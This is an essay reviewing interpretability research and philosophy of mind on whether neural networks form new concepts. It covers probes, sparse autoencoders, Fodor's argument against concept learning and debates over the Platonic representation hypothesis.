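# Whether neural networks learn new concepts, and what would count as machine intuition

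## What a concept is in a neural network, and three senses of new

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a large set of numbers that no programmer chose. Engineers choose the program's layout and its task, such as labelling photographs, winning a board game or predicting the next word of a text. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the program does the task well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Trained networks have a good deal of internal structure, but researchers disagree about whether that structure amounts to concepts and whether any of those concepts are new.

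Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway", but nobody had labelled an airplane. One unit, number 150, nevertheless responded strongly to airplanes. They tested the unit on ImageNet, a separate collection of labelled object photographs that the network had never processed. A single cutoff on the unit's output separated airliners and warplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, a measure on which guessing scores 50%. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, had already reported object detectors in a network trained only to classify scenes.

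To tell whether the network acquired the concept of an airplane, and whether that concept was new, we need to understand the basics of how it works and then decide what counts as a concept.

### Weights, activations and directions

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. In a common design each unit takes the numbers x₁, x₂, … coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

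output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The weights start out random. The training procedure feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the right answer and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the loss. It then uses calculus to find whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. If a unit that reacts to airplanes helps to separate hangars from warehouses, the adjustments that build such a unit lower the loss, so training can produce one without any instruction to detect airplanes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) makes the same point about networks that predict text. Such a network will learn to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge only if doing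 so improves its predictions.

The weights normally stay fixed after training. The activations, which are the numbers that the units output while the network runs, change from one input to the next. A pattern of activations that stands for something about the input is a representation.

Unit 150 is an easy case because one unit represents most of the property. More often a property is spread over many units, and each unit helps represent many properties. It then helps to treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a vector v, and the projection of the activations a onto v, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, measures how far the point lies along v. A network represents a property as a direction if this number tracks the property. The classic illustration comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers by which language models encode words. Subtracting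 the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

How general this is remains unsettled. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the puzzles in one analogy test and under 30% in a larger one. They distinguish a strong hypothesis, that every property a network uses is represented as a direction, from a weak one, that some properties are. The strong version looks false, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defender can always say that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, property and data for each claim, which seems right.

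For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness, the length of the projection may track how much of the property the input has. The Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees, and Beckmann and Queloz interpret the length as how strongly the input evokes the bridge. In superposition, a layer holds more directions than it has units. The directions cannot then all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction can drift from one layer to the next.

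### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model, often a single weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They train it on inputs whose property they already know and test it on others. Success shows that the information is in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the network uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes studies with conflicting results on whether networks use the information that probes find, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses. A probe may also detect something that is merely correlated with the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, thinks this is less damaging than it sounds, since the activations then still carry information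 about the property indirectly.

A failed probe is also evidence about what a network represents, but limited evidence, because the network may represent the same information in a different form. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on records of Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The network did represent the board, but in terms of whose disc was on each square, which the researchers had not thought to test.

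In an intervention, researchers change some activations and observe whether the output changes as they predicted, which directly tests whether the network uses those activations. Bau and colleagues looked for the units that mattered most to the label "ski resort" and found detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees. When they set four such units to zero, out of 512 in the layer, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Setting the top twenty to zero lowered it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes barely moved (53.3% to 52.6%). This is good evidence that these units do a specific job in the network. It leaves some doubt about what the units stand for, because accuracy would drop in the same way if the "snow" unit responded to white slopes of any kind. Interventions on directions in activation space have a similar weakness.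 *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that occurred alongside the intended one. Shifting activations along that direction then changes more than one thing.

Both tools require a researcher to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of items from a large dictionary, each item being a direction with a strength attached:

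a ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The dictionary has many more items than the layer has units, and training penalises the autoencoder unless nearly all the strengths c are at or near zero for each input. Researchers then collect the inputs on which an item is most active and name the item. Beckmann and Queloz recount how a team at Anthropic, an AI company, found a Golden Gate Bridge item in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet this way. The item was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for photographs of it. When the team forced its strength to ten times the normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". A sparse autoencoder can find candidates that nobody specified, and an intervention can then test them. The dictionary is one of several possible descriptions. Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying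 Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that a different random start can produce a very different dictionary.

### Extension and meaning

If all three tools agree on unit 150, is it the concept of an airplane? Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, addresses this with a distinction between extension and meaning that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The extension of a concept is the set of things that fall under it. Its meaning, as Räz applies the term to networks, includes what follows from it, such as that a cat is an animal, has a head, and usually has fur and four legs. Someone could sort photographs of cats perfectly without knowing any of this.

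Activations give fairly direct access to the extension. A researcher can run the network on a few thousand pictures and list those on which the unit exceeds a cutoff. The list is a sample of the cases the unit groups together, but any such list fits many concepts. Räz suggests that where people see a plane, the network may be registering "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". On ordinary photographs the two descriptions pick out nearly the same cases. The researcher could and should add pictures that separate them, such as matt-black gliders and polished handrails, but each addition rules out only some of the rival concepts.

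The tools also have this weakness because each relies on examples at some point, whether to train a probe or to name a dictionary item. The method of Bau and colleagues is further limited by its list of 1,825 visual concepts. It gives each unit the label that matches best, so a unit that tracks something not on the list still gets a label from it. The standard for a match is also loose. For unit 150, the region of strong activation and the true outlines of airplanes shared 9.0% of their combined area, and the threshold for the published tally of matches was 4%.

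López-Rubio (2020), in *Throwing light on black boxes*, is more confident. In his validation procedure, several people independently look at the image regions that most activate a unit and say what the regions have in common, with no list to choose from. Their agreement with the earlier label partly answers the complaint about fixed lists. It cannot answer the complaint about shiny tubes, since people shown photographs of planes will agree on "plane" whatever the unit responds to. Accordingly, he claims that the network acquires just a "visual category", a set of visual patterns that only a human can connect with a concept.

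Some current research relies on extension alone. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) represents a concept by a finite set of words for its instances, so that "east" and "west" stand in for the concept of compass direction. This makes a concept easy to test for, but a network could group the two words together without representing that a traveller who keeps going east will eventually return from the west.

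Evidence about meaning has to come from relations between representations, and some exists. Räz accepts that networks learn such relations. In the ski-resort result, for example, snow and mountains count towards "ski resort" and do not affect every label equally. Bau and colleagues also studied a network that generates pictures of buildings. Activating its door units added a door where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky. This is a small part of what people know about doors, and a list of door pictures would not reveal it, because it lies in how the network combines its representations. Fewer relations are known for unit 150, and the experiments give no sign that anything connects it with flying, pilots or tickets.

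Language models offer many more relations to examine. According to conceptual role semantics, a philosophical theory, a concept's meaning is the role it plays in inference. Some researchers have applied this theory to language models. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether it fits, on the grounds that the models' inferential patterns do not resemble the processing the theory describes.

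Under a reasonable middle standard, a representation is a concept if it sorts cases, supports inferences and can be reused in new tasks. This is stricter than López-Rubio's visual category and looser than theories that require a conscious mind. Unit 150 does well on sorting and poorly on inference. It was reused to classify a new collection of photographs, though by the researchers rather than by the network itself.

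### New to the network, new to people, new in expressive power

A concept is new to the network if it was absent before training and nobody supplied it as a label or a rule. The airplane detector meets this definition, though Bau and colleagues caution that people supplied the scene labels, and labels as specific as "hangar" may already hint at which objects matter. They therefore examined image generators trained without labels and found units for objects there too, including trees, ovens and chairs.

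A concept is new to people if human experts do not already have and use it. The concept of an airplane fails this test. A way of judging chess positions that a program had developed and no grandmaster had would pass. Räz allows that some of what networks represent corresponds to no human concept, as do Beckmann and Queloz. That alone is weak evidence of discovery, because a representation that nobody can name may be a blend of two familiar concepts or a by-product of the method used to find it.

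A concept is new in expressive power if the learner could not have defined it from the concepts it already had. For example, a learner that has multiplication can define a prime number as a whole number greater than 1 that is not the product of two smaller ones, so for this learner "prime" is only an abbreviation. A learner that has only addition and logical words such as "not" and "every" cannot define the primes, because any set of whole numbers it can define must eventually repeat at a fixed interval, and the primes never do. Acquiring the concept would therefore expand what the second learner can think about.

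Many disputes over machine concepts arise because people switch between these senses. One side reports a detector that nobody programmed and says the network has invented a concept. The other replies that people have known about airplanes for over a century, or that the detector is only a long sum over pixels. All three claims can be true, because the first is about the network's history, the second about human knowledge, and the third about what the network could already define. Checking the training data settles the first question fairly quickly, and the second requires asking experts. The third is harder because it depends on what counts as the network's starting stock of concepts. If that stock includes every function its units could compute, then nothing the network learns is new in expressive power, which is close to the conclusion of an old philosophical argument that learning a concept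 is impossible.

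## The case that networks only recombine what they are given

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of mind, published that argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and revised it over the next thirty years. He concluded that nobody ever learns a genuinely new concept. Many psychologists find this ridiculous, but it has proved difficult to refute. In *Radical Concept Nativism*, Laurence and Margolis (2002) judged the earlier replies inadequate, mainly because they stayed too close to Fodor's framing of the problem. Sceptics about machine concepts can apply the argument to neural networks almost unchanged, because engineers fix a network's layout before it learns anything.

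### Fodor's argument

In the experiments that Fodor had in mind, a person looks at objects, hears which of them count as a "dax" and works out the rule. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, use the rule "small or red" as an illustration. The learner already has concepts such as "small", "red" and "circle" and connectives such as "or", tries out combinations of them, and keeps the one that best fits the examples. Fodor's 1975 argument about such a learner has these premises:

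1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against examples.
2. A learner can form hypotheses only from concepts it already has. Nobody can wonder whether daxes are the small or red things without being able to think "small or red".
3. Some concepts are primitive, meaning that the learner cannot build them from other concepts. A correct hypothesis about a primitive concept would have to contain the concept itself.

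It follows that nobody can learn a primitive concept. A learner can settle on a combination such as "small or red", but could already express that combination, so learning never adds expressive power. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to programming in Python, where no program can add to what the language can express.

What the dax learner does gain, according to Fodor, is a belief about which of the available concepts goes with the word. He called this belief fixation. The point is easiest to see in the statistical version, where the learner gives each hypothesis h a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

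P(h | data) = P(data | h) × P(h) / P(data)

Good evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis from one in a million to near certainty, but not if its starting probability P(h) is zero. Nor can evidence raise the probability of a hypothesis that the learner cannot form. A blog post, *Fodor on concepts* (2013), calls this part of the argument undeniable because induction requires a set of hypotheses to choose from.

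The more concepts are primitive, the more radical the conclusion is. In 1981 Fodor argued that nearly all single-word concepts are primitive, because attempts to define them in simpler terms had failed. He concluded that even "carburetor" had to be innate. He later decided he did not need this premise. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) transcribes a symposium at which he argued that being able to think about a property is enough for having the concept of it. To learn that bachelors are unmarried men, a person must think about being an unmarried man, and anyone who can do that already has the concept of a bachelor. On this version of the argument, even definable concepts cannot be learned. Fodor added that the ability to sort things is only a symptom of having a concept, so he would not have accepted unit 150's success with airliners as evidence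 that the network had a concept.

Fodor allowed that people could acquire concepts without learning them. A gosling imprints on its mother without testing a hypothesis, and a blow to the head might conceivably leave someone with a new concept. Fodor would not count either as learning, because he required the experience to give the learner a reason for what it acquires.

### The functions a network can reach

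A network's layout defines a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training picks a member of the family. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and is active when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. No weights will make it active only when exactly one input is 1. It would have to be active for each input alone, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It would also have to be inactive when both inputs are 0 and when both are 1, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. The two sums contradict each other, so training cannot make the unit compute this function.

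If an engineer adds one more unit, h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), then x₁ + x₂ − 2h gives the right answer in all four cases. The engineer expanded what the network could express, and training only has to find the weights. Size alone does not remove the difficulty. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) cites a theorem that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units, but someone still chose the number of units in any particular network in advance.

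Fodor's conclusion about expressive power therefore holds for an ordinary network, but it is close to a truism. His second premise applies much less well. The dax learner represents a hypothesis and then tests it. A network in training has one setting of its weights at a time, and at the start nothing in it represents the setting it will end up with. An engineer can describe the family of possible settings, but the network cannot use that description to think. Rule and Piantadosi regard setting parameters as a kind of hypothesis testing, which is true in a broad sense, but the circularity arises only if the learner must represent a hypothesis before testing it. Training also differs from a blow to the head, because each adjustment depends on how the network's answer differed from the right one.

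Timothy Rogers and James McClelland presented a test case at Niyogi and Snedeker's symposium. Their network learned facts about four families of eight items. Each family had its own inputs and output properties, so items from different families shared neither, but all the information passed through the same intermediate units. After training, items in the same position within their own families tended to have similar activation patterns in those units, although the patterns captured finer distinctions imperfectly. The layout allowed the network to group these items from the start, as Fodor could reply, but it also allowed countless groupings that the network never formed, so a network has a concept only in a very weak sense if its layout merely allows it.

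### Placeholders, programs and lucky guesses

Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, answers Fodor with the example of children learning to count through a process she calls bootstrapping. As Rule and Piantadosi describe her account, a child first learns the words "one, two, three, four" as a list of empty placeholders. The child then matches the first few words to mental representations of small sets, notices that the next word goes with one more object, and extends the pattern to the rest of the list. The words get their number meanings together, from their places in the list, and they cover numbers far larger than the child's innate representations can.

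The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a child who can draw this analogy already had the means to express the whole numbers. Bootstrapping would then bring a latent concept into use without adding expressive power. Carey replies that if the potential to develop a concept counts as possessing it, even the strongest opponent of innate ideas would agree that people possess all their concepts at birth. She seems right that potential is different from possession, and so that a learner can acquire concepts that are new to the learner. But she does not say exactly which analogies a child can draw, so the question of expressive power remains open. Her reply also applies to some extent to language models, whose word vectors start at random values and acquire their roles together during training.

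Rule and Piantadosi, who have also worked with Joshua Tenenbaum on learning as a form of programming, question whether there is any expressive power left to gain. Some very simple systems can express every possible computation. Combinatory logic, for example, has two primitives, K and S, with the rules Kxy = x and Sxyz = xz(yz). Neither is the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, but the combination SKK is:

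SKKx = Kx(Kx) = x

One can build all of arithmetic and any computer program this way. If the mind is a computation and has primitives this powerful, then no concept lies beyond its expressive power, and it makes no sense to demand that learning extend that power. But the primitives contain each concept only as a possible combination. A learner still has to find SKK among all the strings of S and K, and picking one item out of 2ⁿ equally likely candidates takes n bits of information. Building a concept and keeping it for later use is therefore learning, and the concept is new to the learner.

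An obvious objection is that people have finite memories and so cannot express every computation. Rule and Piantadosi use this limit to support their case. A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot express a concept that takes six primitives. But if it groups the primitives into two chunks of three and names each chunk, the concept takes only two symbols, so learning has extended what the mind can express. Fodor accepted that memory limits matter in practice but thought them theoretically uninteresting, which is strange given that every actual learner has them.

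Chunking thus produces concepts that let a system with limited memory express things it could not express before. This helps a system that can store named results and build on them. It helps a fixed-size network less, because training does not change the family of functions the network can compute.

Deigan (2023), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, challenges the circularity. Fodor assumed that doing something requires the ability to do it, but a beginner at darts can hit the bullseye by luck. Likewise, a learner that draws hypotheses at random may draw one that it could not have produced on demand. If the hypothesis passes its test and the learner stores it under a label, the learner can then use it reliably. This too yields a concept that is new to the learner, but only where chance plays a real part in the search.

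### Concepts read in by the observer

None of these replies shows that networks acquire concepts. People may be reading concepts into structure that only correlates with them. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, develops this objection without a very demanding standard for what counts as a concept. He doesn't require language, and he takes seriously the case of Alex, a parrot that answered questions about whether unfamiliar objects matched in colour or shape. On the account he uses, an animal has a concept of a colour only if it can contrast that colour with another and combine both with properties of a different kind, such as shapes. Concepts must also be open to revision and to new connections.

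Boge argues that networks have functional concept proxies rather than concepts. A structure in a network is a proxy, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the causal role of a concept in all of those tasks but not in at least one task outside the set. He compares it to a person who votes on someone's behalf at a meeting but does not take over the rest of their job.

Boge's main evidence comes from the image generators that Bau and colleagues studied. Some units in them caused greyish-violet smudges, and switching those units off improved the pictures. Nobody who understands bedrooms connects beds with violet smudges, so Boge infers that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels and that neither the smudges nor the beds meant anything to it. This seems too quick. The smudge units may have been faults in how the network drew pictures, and such faults need not reflect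 what it had learned about beds, just as a painter's shaky hand is no evidence about the painter's idea of a bed. The pictures improved without those units, which suggests that the fault was separable from the rest of the network.

Boge also discusses a network that Chang and colleagues trained to detect a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. They reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer helped to distinguish signal from background. In one version of the simulation, this reduced the network to guessing. In another, they also had to remove information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered. The network clearly depended on information that physicists describe with the concept of mass. Boge doubts that it had the concept, since it had no representation of particles colliding or decaying. He expects that it would have failed at tasks that depend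 on how mass relates to those processes, which is plausible, but he reports no experiment that tested this.

Another problem with treating failure outside familiar tasks as the mark of a proxy is that children fail in the same way. The psychologist Dedre Gentner said at the 2005 symposium that young children tend to think a brother is someone who looks like their own brother, and struggle to see how a grown man could be their mother's brother. Most people would say that these children have an incomplete concept of a brother. Boge's distinction is better understood as a matter of degree. It is also more useful that way, because researchers can then measure how widely a network's representation applies.

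Freiesleben offers a more testable standard. A part of a network represents a concept if it is active for instances of the concept and if removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions. He finds only weak evidence that single units meet this standard. In the experiments he reviews, even the best showcase units overlapped with the relevant image regions by no more than 30%, and one network had up to 37 units linked to "airplane". Removing units lowered accuracy on a particular class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Other researchers trained networks with a penalty on units that respond selectively to one class, and performance sometimes improved.

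These figures weaken the case for looking for one unit per concept, but concepts could still be spread over many units. The ski-resort experiment suggests that groups of units do a shared job. Freiesleben himself thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people do not use.

The observer's influence is harder to remove from the search for concepts, as when Bau and colleagues used a fixed list of labels. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, recommends applying several imperfect methods to the same network and trusting the results they agree on. This would catch errors specific to one method but not errors they all share, such as testing only for concepts that people already have.

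The proxy objection supports the claim of mere recombination less than it seems to. Boge allows that a proxy may let a network succeed at tasks where people fail even with all the concepts available to them. The proxy could then track a pattern that is new to people without being a concept. He considers this a serious problem for science, because such a network could make excellent predictions that nobody understands.

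### Categories inherited from the training data

Patrick Winston's early program for learning what an arch is recombined what it was given. Its programmers supplied relations such as "left-of", "above" and "supported by", and the program assembled them into a description that fitted the examples. Boge points out that it could not have developed anything unconnected with those relations. An image classifier is different because it starts from pixel values. A language model is closer to Winston's program because it learns from text whose writers had already divided the world into categories.

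Freiesleben explains that the best possible predictor of a target Y from an input X depends only on the conditional probabilities P(Y | X). For a model that predicts the next word, X is the text so far and P(Y | X) describes how texts of that kind continue. On this argument, a perfect predictor of human writing would continue it as people do, and anything it said that appeared new would only be interpolation between things people had written. Critics similarly describe the AI-assisted proofs of 2026 as recombinations of known ideas.

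The claim that networks only interpolate must mean that new outputs lie between old ones in the network's internal representation. A new text cannot be an interpolation of old texts in the strict mathematical sense. If each text is a list of zeros and ones, a weighted average of several different lists has a fraction in at least one position, so it is not a text. Training produces the internal representation, so calling the process interpolation does not settle whether the network had to form new concepts to place the examples where it did.

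Freiesleben notes that the probabilities determine the best predictor only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. For other inputs, the data don't determine the answer, so the output depends on the network's architecture and how it was trained. That output may be nonsense or a good idea, but it is not a copy of what people would have written.

Even when the data determine the right output, a network can arrive at it in different ways. A network trained on human labels can rely on features that people ignore. Freiesleben's example is the textures typical of sweaters, which predict sweaters well although people recognise sweaters by other means. He speculates that the useful predictive concepts people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. Networks can also learn without human prose. One learned modular addition from examples of sums.

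The argument from data is strongest against claims that a language model discovered a category that its training text already contained. Such claims are easy to make by mistake, since nobody has read all the text. A direct test would be to remove a concept from the training data, train a model on the rest, and check whether it develops the concept anyway. This is feasible for a narrow technical concept but much harder for a common one, because deleting every sentence that contains the word "debt" would still leave many stories about people who owe money.

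## The case that networks form concepts of their own

Deleting a concept from the training data would test whether a network can reinvent something people already know. Some researchers hold that networks also form concepts that nobody has had. Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, illustrated this view in 2022 with two overlapping circles, M for the concepts machines have and H for the concepts people have. The part of M outside H, written M − H, contains the concepts that only machines have.

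Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, claim that M − H is not empty. They also expect the overlap between M and H to shrink on inspection, as a machine's notion of sentiment or good code proves different from the human one. They acknowledge that this is a premise and support it mainly with examples. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of and still do not understand. That is possible, but AlphaGo also searched through many continuations before each move, and a search can find a surprising move without using a general concept. Better evidence comes from a later study in which chess grandmasters learned ideas extracted from the program AlphaZero.

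### Why existing words may not be enough

To explain or control a system, people have to refer to its concepts. Hewitt and colleagues argue that familiar words are poorly suited to this because each one already stands for a human concept. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activation matched fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to expect the unit to treat sarcasm or faint praise as a human reader would, which nobody had shown. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's version probably differs in ways not yet discovered. Concepts in M − H have no familiar word.

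They therefore want new words, and they trained a few into a language model as a demonstration. A useful word needs the right level of detail. A full record of a network's activations is exact but gives people no understanding, while saying that AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position is too vague to predict much. Chess terms such as "fork" and "pin" lie between these extremes. Players can use them in many games and combine them with other words.

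One objection is that people can describe unfamiliar things with the words they have, even if the description is long. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be like having to describe a house every time one mentioned it, and that nobody could then form words like "houseboat". This is a good reason to coin words, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one in their title. If a long description is always available, the existing vocabulary is adequate but inconvenient. The inconvenience still matters for learners with limited memory, as Rule and Piantadosi's argument about chunking implies.

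Another objection is that the two circles will merge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues answer that models still react to changes that mean nothing to people, such as when one irrelevant word in a prompt drastically alters the response. They add that superhuman systems will widen the gap, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what those systems do. But a system can outperform people without having any concept they lack, as a pocket calculator does at long division.

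### Concepts shaped by the task

Kim's diagram does not explain how a machine would form its own concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes training as a form of conceptual engineering, the philosophical term for assessing concepts and redesigning them to serve some purpose better. Machine learning researchers used to do similar work by hand when they chose which features of the data to feed into a model. Deep networks do not need this step. InceptionV1, an image classifier trained only on labelled photographs, developed detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and used them together to detect cars.

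"Engineering" is partly a metaphor, because a philosopher can state what a concept is for and compare alternatives, whereas training only adjusts weights to lower the loss. The comparison still helps explain why a network's concepts would differ from human ones, since training tends to strengthen representations that help with the task, whether or not people would find them natural, as with Freiesleben's sweater textures.

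Following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, Ayonrinde and Jaburi count activations as representing a property only if they carry information about it and the network uses that information. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. Suppose researchers copy the activations for an airplane into the network while it processes a photograph of an empty runway. If the activations represent airplanes, the network should become more likely to treat the picture as containing one. This test rules out activations that merely accompany a property, but activations that track a shortcut could also pass.

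Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science to argue that such representations correspond to real things. The success of our best scientific theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth, so they are probably close to it. Likewise, a network's success on new data would be miraculous if its representations matched nothing in the world. This is unconvincing for a narrow task, because a network can do well on new photographs of sweaters by relying on recurring textures, without grasping what a sweater is. The argument becomes stronger as the range of tasks widens, because few shortcuts work across many tasks.

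### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If only a few representations work across very many tasks, different networks might end up with the same ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are indeed converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, the shadows are data such as photographs and sentences, from which capable networks are supposed to recover the reality that produced them.

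"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Each added task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that can handle all the tasks. Larger networks can express more functions, so the best solution is more likely to be among them. Training also favours simple solutions, which should stop large networks from reaching the same answers in needlessly different ways.

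They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. The world is a series of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions the best such network gives each observation a vector so that the product of two vectors equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

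PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If fire and smoke each occur in 10% of moments and together in 8%, the value is log(0.08 / 0.01), or log 8. Pictures of fire and smoke occur together exactly as often as descriptions of them do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on text learn the same similarities.

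Something like this happens with colours. Huh and colleagues computed how similar colours were from how often they occurred together in images, and compared the result with the similarities in language models trained on text. Both sets of similarities roughly matched those that people perceive. But the proof does not apply where two kinds of data carry different information, as images and text do for most things. One picture has many possible descriptions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

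### How researchers measure convergence

The activations of two networks cannot be compared number by number, because the networks may have different sizes and their units have no common order. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and listed the ten nearest neighbours of each item within each model. The score for item i is the share of neighbours on which the models agree:

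score(i) = (number of neighbours in both lists) / k, with k = 10

The average over all items is 1 if the lists always match and about 0.01 if they are unrelated. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, so fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this alignment is strong or weak.

Researchers have since challenged both the trend and its interpretation. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers inflate these measures, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The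 correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed about which items were near each other, but not about how near. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker form of convergence "Aristotelian".

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question even the agreement on neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models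 and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so the drop was not just an effect of the measure. When they instead counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection, agreement between vision and language held steady.

Short captions may leave out what the vision model registers, so Koepke and colleagues tested descriptions of up to 500 words. Longer descriptions raised agreement at first, but it levelled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently, and they borrow the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word *Umwelten*, which refers to the distinct perceptual worlds of different animals. They also found that agreement no longer rose with ability among recent language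 models when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The newest test partly restores that trend. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model on several sets of captions. The correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its alignment with the vision model was 0.66 with careful captions written by people, 0.59 when those captions were cut to a tenth of their length, and 0.46 with Wikipedia's noisier captions. The best alignment scores between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But Herbst and colleagues used the coarse comparison that Koepke and colleagues criticised, looking for ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Their results show that poor captions had hidden some agreement, but do not settle the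 disagreement over details. They also found no significant link between alignment and performance on a test of school mathematics, so convergence with vision models is a poor guide to mathematical concepts.

Even robust agreement could have more than one explanation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of it may reflect spurious correlations rather than a common reality. Shuffling the captions removes agreement due to chance, but not agreement that arises because people photograph and write about the same things. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

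### What convergence would mean for unfamiliar concepts

Agreement between networks is not enough to shrink M − H, because two networks could converge on a concept that no person has. People must converge with them too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, provide some evidence that they do. They gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. The models that did best also arranged the concepts in the most similar ways. In one of these models, the similarities between concepts correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.46 for an older set of word vectors.

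This is good evidence of a large overlap, but the study could not have found much outside it. Most of the concepts came from a database of everyday objects with English names, and the models had learned from human writing. A new concept would more likely be a fine distinction within a specialised subject, and Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement on fine distinctions.

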